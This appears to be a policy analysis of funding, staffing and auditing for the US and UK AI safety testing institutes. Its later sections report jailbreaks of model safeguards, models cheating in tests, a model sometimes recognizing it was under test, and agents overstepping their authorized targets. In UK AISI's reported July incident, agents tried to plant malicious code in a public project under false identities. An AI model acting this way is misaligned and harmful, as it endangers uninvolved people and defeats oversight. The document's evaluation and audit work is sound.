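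Press reports put UK AISI's budget at six or eight times the American one, depending on whether they count the loan in the American figure. Transformer includes it, which brings the American budget to $15 million and the ratio to almost six, while ABC News leaves it out and gets eight using $10 million. Both ratios imply that Britain spends $80 million to $90 million a year. A mid-2025 memo from the Federation of American Scientists, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, gives a ratio of about ten, but the British figure it lists is the institute's initial funding of £100 million, which wasn't a yearly budget.

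The British government's 2025 Spending Review gave UK AISI £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. That would be £60 million a year over four years (about $80 million at an assumed $1.33 to the pound) or £80 million a year over three (about $106 million), so the press ratios fit four years better. The £120 million that the government pledged in October 2026 would be additional.

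Even these figures aren't quite comparable. UK AISI passes some of its money to outside researchers. For example, Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million program with grants of up to £200,000. UK AISI also has priority access to public computers, while the American center would have to rent or borrow computers.

The EU AI Office is easier to compare by staff. At the American cost of $350,000 a person, the 36 people in its evaluation unit would cost about $12.6 million a year, so the unit is close in scale to the American center.

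IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to testing as Britain does. That looks too high. The federal budget is roughly four times the British government's, so the same share would be about $350 million. Budget share is also a poor guide, since testing a model takes the same work whatever the country's size.

### What Congress has done about 2027

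The president's fiscal 2027 budget request included $27 million for the center: $11 million to continue its existing work and $16 million for faster testing of frontier models, evaluations of Chinese models, and assessments of AI progress at home and abroad. The White House prepared the request before Anthropic released Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, so it doesn't reflect the jump in AI hacking ability that followed.

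H.R. 9363, the bill to put the center into law, would authorize $20 million a year, less than the president requested. Transformer explains that a House rule keeps bills like this one from exceeding a ceiling that the Appropriations Committee sets, currently $20 million for the center. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the center needs closer to $100 million, and his draft Great American AI Act would authorize the full $100 million. An authorization only permits spending, and the money has to come from a separate appropriations bill.

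Those bills have moved slowly. The House Appropriations Committee finished *H.R. 8845* (2026) in May. The bill would give NIST's main research account $725 million, excluding local projects, according to the committee's Democrats. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own text on November 12, and the summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST but no figure for the center. NIST received about $1.8 billion in 2026, although the two totals may not cover the same accounts. If NIST's overall budget shrinks, the center will have to compete harder for its share.

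Congress had passed none of the regular spending bills when the fiscal year began on October 1. A stopgap law runs to December 11 and largely repeats 2026 funding levels, according to an analysis of military construction funding quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). By late November the White House was sending Congress its requests for another stopgap, Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF* reports.

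If the center is on the same terms, it is operating on $10 million a year. The loan was meant only for 2025 and 2026, so unless the center saved some of it, its funding fell by a third at the start of October.

### How IFP reaches $84 million

IFP's plan describes two versions of the center. The limited version, at $26 million a year, would run core tests for weapons, hacking, propaganda and hidden flaws on new American and foreign models, but would have little capacity to work with industry or the intelligence agencies. The equipped version, at $84 million, would do everything the administration's AI Action Plan assigns to the center.

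The larger estimate starts from four areas of work. The staff numbers in the table are arithmetic from IFP's $350,000 a person.

| Work | Yearly cost | Technical and policy staff |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5m | 10 |
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6m | 70 |
| Monitoring AI and running tests | $13.7m | 39 |
| Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries | $10.2m | 29 |

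Together these cost $52.0 million, enough for about 149 people. IFP adds 10 percent for overhead, which brings the cost to $57.2 million. It then adds 10 percent of that $57.2 million for contracts and grants, and another 8 percent of it for computing, for a total of $67.5 million.

The remaining $16.5 million has to be the cost of support staff, including the extra overhead, contracts and computing that come with a larger payroll. IFP says it assumed one support person for every six to ten technical staff, but by the same arithmetic that ratio gives a total of only $74 million to $79 million. A total of $84 million requires about one support person for every four technical staff. An official who wants to defend the $84 million figure should first check which ratio IFP's spreadsheet uses.

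The higher ratio may be more realistic. It would make support staff about 20 percent of the center, and the Federation of American Scientists expects support staff to make up 15 to 20 percent of the body it proposes.

IFP may also have counted some overhead twice. It reached its $350,000 figure by multiplying a salary of $195,200 by 1.8, to match the ratio of operating costs to salaries at NIST. That multiplier should already cover most overhead, and without the further 10 percent IFP adds for it, the total falls to about $76 million. IFP also uses the same salary for everyone, which it admits is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers.

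### Computing costs and how long tests last

The 8 percent for computing comes to about $5.7 million a year in the $84 million budget. This is plenty for tests that run on a developer's servers or a commercial service. GPT-6 Astra's median cost for solving UK AISI's hardest simulated network was $429, and at that rate the allowance would pay for about 13,000 successful attempts.

The computing budget looks much too small if the center has to retrain open-weight models as criminals might, or keep copies of frontier models on its own machines. A fixed percentage is also a bad way to plan for a cost that grows so fast. If the computing bill tripled each year, which is the low end of one published estimate for standard tests, it would reach $51 million after two years and push the whole budget to about $130 million. Officials should probably give computing its own budget line and revise it every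 year, so that a rise doesn't use up the money for staff.

The other doubtful assumption behind IFP's staffing plan is that tests will last a long time. IFP expects engineers to build a first wave of tests and then move to other work, such as running them. Suppose, to simplify, that the whole $24.6 million for developing tests and standards were spent on tests. If each test lasted four years, replacing a quarter of them each year would cost about $6 million, and the center could move more than $18 million of staff time to other work. If each lasted only one year, the center would have to replace all of them annually and could not move any staff time.

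Given what happened to UK AISI's hardest cyber test, a hacking team should expect to keep building new tests, and no one knows when the engineers working on hidden flaws would be free for other work. The $84 million is therefore easier to defend as a starting budget than as one that will cover more work in later years.

### Why other estimates are higher

The Federation of American Scientists' memo proposes a larger body called CAISI+. It would employ 80 to 150 technical staff and cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. Spread over its proposed five-year first authorization, the setup cost adds $31 million to $55 million a year.

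| Estimate | Yearly cost | Staff | Setup cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP, limited | $26m | About 57 (arithmetic) | None given |
| IFP, equipped | $84m | About 185 (arithmetic) | None given |
| Federation of American Scientists | $67m–$155m | 80–150 technical | $155m–$275m |
| Stein and colleagues | $35m per 100 staff (arithmetic) | Hundreds | None given |

Part of the gap comes from CAISI+'s extra jobs. It would research how to keep AI systems under control and, in an emergency, warn the president directly through the same channels used for terrorism warnings.

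The largest addition is a secure computing facility with no connection to outside networks. Some tests need the model's weights, and a government that holds them has to stop foreign spies from stealing them. The memo cites an estimate that 128 to 512 specialized chips would be enough. Even at an assumed $50,000 each, 512 chips would cost about $26 million, a small part of the setup cost. Most of the money would probably go to the building and its defenses. The facility could easily go over budget, since the memo also cites a warning that no existing data center is secure enough and that reaching that level will take new research.

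The argument for the facility is that without it the government can examine a closed model only in ways its developer allows. The objection is that storing several companies' models in one place would create a target more valuable than any single company's servers. The memo's cheaper option is to start in the Energy Department's existing classified facilities. That seems the better first step, because officials could find out how often they need the weights before paying for a building.

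The two estimates also differ in spending per technical employee. CAISI+ would spend between $0.8 million and $1.0 million, if its low cost estimate is matched with its low staffing estimate and its high with its high. IFP's equipped center would spend less than $0.6 million, counting its policy staff as technical. UK AISI has 100 or more technical staff and a budget of $80 million to $90 million, so it spends up to $0.9 million on each. That is more than IFP plans to spend, even though UK AISI's salaries are below private-sector levels. Grants to outsiders explain some of the difference, but IFP's 10 percent for contracts and grants may be too low.

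Stein and colleagues estimate how many people are needed to oversee AI by looking at the staffing of regulators in other industries. They count about 1,200 people overseeing medical devices in the United States, 1,800 overseeing aviation and 40 overseeing nuclear cybersecurity. They adjust each number to the size of the American AI industry, which they put at $25 billion. This gives 100 to 200 people for AI based on medical devices, 600 to 900 based on aviation, and 1,250 to 2,000 based on nuclear cybersecurity. They conclude that a country like the United States might need hundreds of people.

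The adjustment is very rough, as Stein and colleagues acknowledge. It scales 40 nuclear specialists up to as many as 2,000 because the nuclear industry is small, and it would double the staff if AI revenue doubled, even if the same few companies released the same number of models. Their other estimate is more useful for planning. It assumes that a test involving sensitive information could take up to a dozen people for a single threat. Four such threats would need up to 48 people, which IFP's limited center could provide if it did little else.

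Stein and colleagues also envision a regulator whose staff would inspect companies' management and security as well as their models, whereas IFP's estimate is for a center with no regulatory powers. A government that wants an EU-style regulator should therefore expect to pay more than $84 million, and one that wants only a testing team can probably pay less.

### Hiring is slower than budgeting

A larger budget helps only as fast as the center can hire people. IFP's salary figure of $195,200 was the maximum on the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that people who can test models could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants them to come to government for "tours of duty".

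Agencies have some ways around the limit. NIST can use special pay scales for senior scientists, and the Federation of American Scientists recommends adding direct hiring and retention bonuses. A Senate bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, would widen the government's authority to hire AI experts, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. The bill would also require audits of temporary fellows, which is sensible because many of them will come from developers and expect to return.

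Paying 30 senior researchers double the standard salary would cost about $5.9 million more a year, before benefits, which is small compared with the total budget. The obstacle is the legal limit on pay, so a bill that raised the budget without changing the pay rules might mostly fund junior staff and contractors.

Hiring gradually could spread out the cost. IFP's figures come to about $454,000 per person, including overhead, contracts and computing, so $15 million supports 33 people. If the center started with 33 people and added 50 a year (a hypothetical rate), it would need about $26 million in the first year, $49 million in the second and $72 million in the third, reaching $84 million in the fourth.

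On that schedule, the president's $27 million is about right for the first year, but the request contains no plan for the second. Skilled people are less likely to leave good jobs for a center whose budget Congress renews a few months at a time, so a commitment to grow could matter as much as the first year's money. The Federation of American Scientists asks for a multi-year appropriation for this reason.

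### Appropriations, transfers and gifts

Ordinary appropriations are the best way to fund permanent salaries because the public can see who pays and the center has no obligation to any company. However, they can arrive late, as the stopgap shows.

The Commerce Department could give the center more money without a new appropriation, within limits. IFP says NIST's main research account is about $1.1 billion and that managers can redirect roughly 70 percent of it. Raising the center's budget from $15 million to $84 million would take about 9 percent of that flexible money. But MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal* reports that under the 2026 budget law, an agency needs Congress's approval to redirect money if doing so cuts a program's funding or staff by more than 5 percent. Taking 5 percent of all the flexible money would raise about $38 million, which is enough for the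 limited center but not the equipped one, and the cuts would be unpopular across NIST's laboratories.

Another Commerce Department fund covers one-time expenses and typically has tens of millions of dollars a year. It would be better suited to building a secure room or developing the first version of a test than to paying ongoing salaries.

Other agencies can also buy tests from the center or lend it staff, though IFP considers these stopgaps. These arrangements would also shift the work toward the interests of agencies with money, so a minister or secretary who wants public safety work done may have to pay for it directly.

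Private gifts are another option. The proposed EPIC Act would create a foundation through which companies and charities could support NIST's work. IFP sees the foundation as a way to pay for fellowships and partnerships, with appropriations still covering the center's core work. METR's fundraising shows that plenty of private money is available for testing, but the companies with the strongest interest in the center include those whose models it tests.

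The foundation could refuse gifts from developers and their large investors, though this would mean turning away some of its richest donors. Publishing every gift would help but wouldn't be enough, because a center that expected another donation next year would still have a reason to avoid offending the donor. Fellowships funded by charities carry less risk, as long as the center chooses the fellows.

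### Charging developers

Stein and colleagues recommend paying for public testing with a mixture of taxes and industry fees. The basic argument for fees is fairness, since developers create the risk and profit from the models. Fees could also grow with the industry, and the budget wouldn't depend on Congress passing a bill on time.

Fees can pay for faster reviews, but they can also give companies a say in how an agency works, as American drug regulation shows. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged companies for reviewing new drugs since 1992, when they were complaining of long delays. The money paid for more reviewers, and reviews became much faster. But Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its performance goals, including review times, with the industry. Critics argue that this makes reviewers treat the companies as customers.

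The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all its budget from the companies it oversees, partly through an annual fee on each operating reactor. Operators owe the fee whether or not the regulator finds a problem. This protects the regulator's independence better than charging for each review, although the industry still has a reason to lobby for a smaller agency.

Charging for each test would work especially badly for AI in Britain and the United States, where developers volunteer their models and could avoid the fee by not volunteering. If Congress or Parliament instead imposed an annual levy on every large developer, each would owe it whether or not it volunteered its models. If the five developers with American agreements split $84 million equally, each would pay $16.8 million a year. That is a small amount for companies of their size but could ruin a new one, so the levy should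 depend on revenue and exempt small firms.

Taxes would still have to fund some of the work. DeepSeek and Moonshot would be unlikely to pay for American tests of their models, and American developers could fairly object to paying for those tests. Legislators might also cut the center's appropriation once fees came in, leaving it no larger and more dependent on industry. The drug law guards against this by allowing the FDA to collect fees only if Congress keeps its own contribution above a minimum. An AI levy should copy that rule but not the law's negotiated deadlines.

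### Relying on allies' tests

Allied governments can stretch these budgets by sharing tests. Transformer reports that the British and American institutes have agreed to share research and model testing, and that they jointly assessed Kimi K3.

In the earlier hacking example, which used invented figures, designing a test took 80 staff-weeks. If a biology test took as long, Britain and the United States would each spend 160 staff-weeks designing their own versions of both. If each designed one and spent 10 staff-weeks learning to use the other's, each would spend 90. The 70 staff-weeks saved by each country would be worth only about $470,000 at American rates, but would free more than a year of a skilled person's time.

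Sharing tests is safer than sharing only the results. A government that has the software and instructions can check a surprising result and keep testing if its ally stops cooperating. Receiving only a report saves another six staff-weeks per model, but the government then has to trust the ally's methods and rely on its continued openness. UK AISI's free testing software, Inspect, makes sharing easier because institutes that use it can run one another's tests with less rebuilding.

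Politics can still interrupt the arrangement. During September's 17-day interruption, even with copies of American tests, UK AISI would have had no new American models to run them on. The US may never share its most sensitive tests, such as the NSA's hacking benchmark, with allies.

If two institutes share a flawed test, their matching results add little evidence, though officials may take them as confirmation. For the most serious risks, it is worth paying two teams to design separate tests.

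Nine countries and the EU launched a wider network of AI institutes in November 2024. The network has run exercises in which several members test the same models and compare methods. The Future of AI Innovation Act would add an American-led coalition on standards and research that excludes China unless China meets certain trade conditions.

A small country's only realistic plan is to rely on other institutes' tests, because it can't afford an $84 million budget and developers have little reason to give it early access to their models. It could hire a handful of people who understand those tests well enough to judge the results, and spend the rest of its money on work no ally will do for it, such as checking how models behave in its own language.

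Britain and the United States can divide the work more evenly, but each would then depend on the other's priorities. The American center has no instruction to study fraud or abuse imagery, so it could rely on Britain for both. That would save money, but if a British minister narrowed UK AISI's work again and dropped both, neither country would have anyone testing for them. The two governments could reduce this risk by agreeing in writing which tests each will maintain and to give a year's notice before dropping one. Hiring a small team and building a replacement might take about that long.

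## Checking whether the assessments were worth their cost

The simplest way for a government to account for money spent on tests is to count the tests. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* put the American center's total at more than 40 evaluations, and Britain's ministry counted more than 30 tested models by July. These totals are outputs, which measure how much testing was done. An outcome is a change that a test caused, such as a developer fixing a flaw or holding back a release, a hospital preparing for a new kind of attack, or a harm being prevented. NIST mentioned "voluntary product improvements" in its announcement but didn't name any.

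Avoided harm is the most important outcome and the hardest to observe. IFP's $84 million center would pay for itself if it prevented about 9 percent of the AI-linked losses that the FBI counted in 2025, or less than a tenth of 1 percent of the yearly harm in Righetti's scenario of AI-assisted biological attacks. Nobody could tell whether the center had met the biological target, though it sounds much easier. An auditor therefore has to look for evidence in how people used the assessment results.

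### Where a finding gets lost

A test averts harm only if all of these things happen:

- Testers find a real danger.
- They tell somebody who can act on it.
- That person does something they wouldn't have done anyway.
- The action works, and goes on working.
- Somebody would otherwise have caused the harm.

A finding can be missed or ignored at any of these points. Testers who give a model poor tools may miss what it can do. Officials may decide for reasons other than the test results, as they seem to have done when they restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The news site Forkast argues that the government was inconsistent, because it let OpenAI release GPT-5.6 broadly even though UK AISI had found jailbreaks in it that were potentially more severe than those in Fable 5. Outsiders can't easily compare the severity of two jailbreaks, but if Forkast is right, the test results didn't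 determine the decisions.

A developer may also have known about a flaw already, in which case the government gets credit for a fix the developer would have made anyway. Or the developer may block the attack that testers reported but leave similar ones working.

### Flaws that developers fixed

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes the clearest American success. CAISI, the American center, found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for a user. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have taken over the computer session and impersonated the user on other websites. The testers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, then found a way to exploit them that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. CAISI had early access to the product but attacked the released version, so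 some users may have been exposed before the fix.

UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports in the same year about its safeguards against biological misuse. Some led OpenAI to change the product, and others led it to retrain its filters or change how it enforced its rules. By the end, UK AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger. Getting past them took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, which would probably have got an ordinary attacker banned. This is better evidence of the assessments' value than the number of reports, because it describes how much harder an attack had become.

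Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two kinds of response to government findings. Anthropic patched a weakness that let testers get past its filters by falsely claiming that a human had reviewed the material. When testers found a more complex jailbreak, the company restructured the safeguard to deal with the whole class of attack. An auditor should give the restructuring much more weight than the patch. Anthropic didn't say which government's team made each finding.

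Both NIST and AISI have cited these two company posts as examples of what their testing achieves, so the government statements don't independently confirm the companies' accounts. The companies also have an interest in good relations with their testers.

The record for GPT-5.6 is more mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks, which work on many harmful requests, in every round of testing the model's hacking safeguards, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks before launch, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. The Decoder reported that UK AISI had already found a universal jailbreak in the previous model, GPT-5.5.

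If this continues, the number of fixed flaws will keep growing while each new model remains about as easy to break. The time testers need to find a new jailbreak after each fix would be a better measure. It could still understate the time a criminal would need, because UK AISI could see the safety monitor's reasoning and the filters' real-time decisions, which a criminal couldn't.

OpenAI measured the effect of one set of fixes. A jailbreak found by its own automated search succeeded on 10 percent of tasks before the fixes and on none afterwards. Auditors need this kind of before-and-after figure, although this one covers only one attack.

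### Credit in system cards

Transformer found that recent system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's tests and safeguards, credit UK AISI with finding several flaws and the American center with finding none. The jailbreaks described in the GPT-5.6 card support the finding about UK AISI.

The American half of Transformer's count of flaws is easy to overinterpret. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 has sections on the American center's biology and hacking tests. These concern the model's abilities, so they don't contradict the count, but they show that the center was at work. The center also tests safeguards, which a count of flaws in cards would miss entirely. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it said the center's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

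Credit is also an imperfect measure because cards don't always name the tester. Anthropic attributes one finding about its Mythos 5.1 model to an unnamed "partner", which could be a government body or a private company. A team that tests strong safeguards and finds nothing gets no credit, though its result may be just as useful as a discovered flaw.

Rewarding institutes for credit would also give testers a reason to collect small, easy flaws and to stay on good terms with the company writing the card. An auditor would do better to use the institute's own log of what it reported, when, and what the developer did next. Outsiders can still examine the cards. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares Anthropic's cards with one another and with those of OpenAI and Google to judge how far readers can verify them, though comparing cards can't reveal findings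 that the developer left out.

### Whether tests anticipated the summer incidents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI all disclosed that AI agents under test had reached outside systems. Assessments had given some warning that this could happen.

The GPT-5.6 card, dated July 9, reports that the model tried to cheat in 12 percent of samples in UK AISI's hacking tests. On one impossible task, it ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert at the institute. The alert probably came before UK AISI's own incident at the end of July, since OpenAI dated at least one later addition to the card and the passage about the alert has no such date. METR detected so much cheating that it didn't consider its measurement of the model's abilities robust. OpenAI also found in its tests that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what a user wanted, though it rarely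 did.

So the testers had seen the tendency to cheat, but not how far an agent would take it. UK AISI later wrote that its agents' behavior reached a severity "we did not anticipate". The trend may even have been reassuring, because GPT-5.5 had tried to cheat slightly more often, in 15 percent of samples.

The warning in the finding seems not to have affected the response. UK AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and it admits it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. The alert in its own systems would have been a good time to do so.

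OpenAI built a more direct test after the Hugging Face break-in. It gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, and the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. Sol's rate suggests that a test like this could have given a clear warning if it had existed earlier.

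### Harm caused by testing

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how a test can itself endanger the public. The institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, to compare a new simulated network with an existing one. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' hacking filters to measure the models' full ability. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions directed at real people or organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press for its approval.

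Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Mythos 5's rate of 21 percent isn't reliable, because some agents found and reused what earlier ones had left online.

The other five models did not behave this way in the remaining 44 runs, which is weak evidence that they wouldn't. If each had nine runs, a model that behaved this way one time in ten would still have had almost a 40 percent chance of not doing so in any of them.

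UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm. A human reviewer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in a protected environment. The institute acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

The activity began on July 25. General security monitoring detected it on July 28, and staff stopped the tests within about an hour. However, the institute had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it had to go beyond the intended task to succeed. Agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed. OpenAI (2026) adds that the instructions named several systems as off limits but didn't explain how the agents could use the internet.

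During a test by Irregular, a private evaluator, an OpenAI model broke into a real website. Irregular had told OpenAI's models that they were working offline, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet, and the name invented for the target happened to belong to the real site. The model treated the site as part of the exercise. When OpenAI disclosed the incident, Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's own data.

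The people affected never agreed to take part in these tests, and no testing budget includes the harm to them. The institute also lost staff time to its investigation and the pause that followed. If the pause kept 10 people from their usual work for eight weeks (invented numbers), it used 80 staff-weeks, as much as designing a new hacking test in the earlier example.

UK AISI argues that it exists to uncover this kind of behavior, and the incident did reveal something new. It also led the institute to make safety changes, including checks that agents can complete its tasks as intended. But the institute probably could have learned much of this without exposing anyone. Forkast reports that UK AISI later saw GPT-6 Astra attack software projects and create fake identities in simulated environments. An auditor should weigh what the institute learned in July against the avoidable exposure of the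 public.

### Delay, lost usefulness and false reassurance

A test that delays a release also has a cost. Suppose, again using an invented figure, that a new model would be worth $10 million a day to its users. A nine-day delay would cost them $90 million, more than IFP's proposed center would spend in a year.

Testing doesn't have to delay a release if it runs while the developer is still working on the model. Private testers began attacking GPT-5.6's safeguards on June 3, more than a month before the release, and OpenAI improved the safeguards as the results came in. An auditor should count as delay only the days by which a government test pushed back the release, and should treat those days as a benefit if the model turns out to be dangerous.

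Fixes can also hinder useful work. Anthropic said its new filter for Fable 5 flags harmless coding requests more often. OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful hacking activity as those on earlier models, but the company warned that they can get in the way of legitimate users. A review that counts a stricter filter as a success should subtract the useful work the filter prevents.

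False reassurance is harder to measure, because it depends on what people stop doing after a good result. Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous, each would cause $1 billion in harm, and ordinary precautions by businesses would halve that harm. Without tests, businesses take the precautions and the total harm is $5 billion. Then suppose a test catches eight of the 10, officials prevent all the harm from those eight, and businesses drop their precautions for every model that passes. The two missed models cause $2 billion in harm, so the test is still well worth running.

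If the test catches only four of the 10, the six missed models cause $6 billion in harm, and the country would have been better off without the test. With these invented numbers, a test has to catch more than half of the dangerous models to reduce harm. The example leaves out what businesses save by dropping precautions, but it shows why officials should publish what a test could have missed along with its result.

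UK AISI found no confirmed case of GPT-5.6 Sol sabotaging AI safety research unprompted, but it warned that the test covered few scenarios and that the model sometimes recognized that it was being tested. A reader who skipped the warning could have concluded that the model generally stayed within its instructions. Weeks later, the model took unauthorized actions in the institute's own hacking test.

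The American center's favorable opinion of Fable 5's safeguards is riskier to rely on, since the public has only Anthropic's description of it. The administration had stopped the center from publishing its assessments, so outsiders couldn't check what the center had tested or what doubts it had.

### A review that an auditor could run

A useful review must begin before a model's release, because people tend to believe afterwards that they expected what happened. For each major test, the team writes down what it expects to find and which results would lead someone to act. It also estimates the probability of events in the following year, such as criminals using the model in a serious attack, or testers finding a new jailbreak within a week of a fix.

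The auditor can then grade these predictions with the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy:

score = (p − o)²

Here *p* is the predicted probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. A team that had given a 10 percent chance that one of its agents would act against an outside system during 2026 would have scored 0.81, and a team that had said 60 percent would have scored 0.16. One prediction is little evidence of a team's accuracy, so the auditor needs the average score over many. The auditor should also choose the questions, so that the team can't improve its average with easy ones.

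After release, the auditor compares the predictions with a log of real incidents. For each incident, the auditor checks whether anyone tested for the danger, whether the test found it, and whether anyone acted on the result. A danger that nobody tested for may need a new program, and one that a test missed may need a better test. Adding testers won't help if the team found the danger and nobody acted.

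The opposite case, in which a team warned of a danger and nothing happened, is harder to judge. The warning may have been wrong, or the developer may have fixed the problem because of it. Retesting the model without the fix can show whether the danger was real, but not whether anyone would have exploited it.

A second team should also repeat some tests, preferably using its own version. OpenAI's test gave a figure of zero for GPT-6 Astra's tendency to overstep, while UK AISI's simulations gave a very different impression. The tests differ, so both results could be correct, but an official who had seen only OpenAI's figure would have missed the problem. The second team also needs to know how many attempts a zero is based on, because no failures in 30 attempts is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 10 percent.

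Finally, the institute needs a rule for moving staff out of a program that changes no decisions. A fixed deadline would be unfair to programs that look for rare dangers. If each test has a chance *c* of changing a decision, and the tests are independent, the chance that *n* tests in a row change nothing is

(1 − c)ⁿ

In the earlier worked example, cyber tests had a 20 percent chance of changing a decision and biology tests had a 5 percent chance. If the cyber figure were correct, there would be only about a 9 percent chance that 11 tests would change nothing, so an auditor who saw that result could reasonably conclude that the team had overestimated its influence. The same result would have a 57 percent chance in a biology program, where the auditor would need 48 tests without a changed decision for equally strong evidence. The auditor should define a changed decision in advance, or teams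 will count every minor adjustment.

Even this rule undervalues some programs, because a developer that expects a government test may fix problems beforehand, and those fixes won't appear in the record. The auditor can ask developers about this in confidence, though they may overstate the tests' influence to win the institute's goodwill.

A national audit office would be a good choice to run the review because it has no stake in the institute's budget, but some of its staff would need security clearances. UK AISI announced narrower checks after its July incident. It planned an independent review by METR and began looking through past tests for similar behavior. Those checks can make testing safer, but they don't establish whether the testing is worth the money.

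An auditor could also check Senator Budd's claim that the American center's publications help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. The auditor could ask a sample of companies whether they had read the reports on DeepSeek and whether they had chosen a different model as a result.

In biology, 48 tests could take a decade, so the auditor needs a quicker check. One option is an exercise that gives the responsible officials an invented but realistic test result, above the threshold they agreed to beforehand, and a day to decide what to do. If they can't agree on any action, or lack the power to take it, the institute should move some of the program's staff to other work until that changes.
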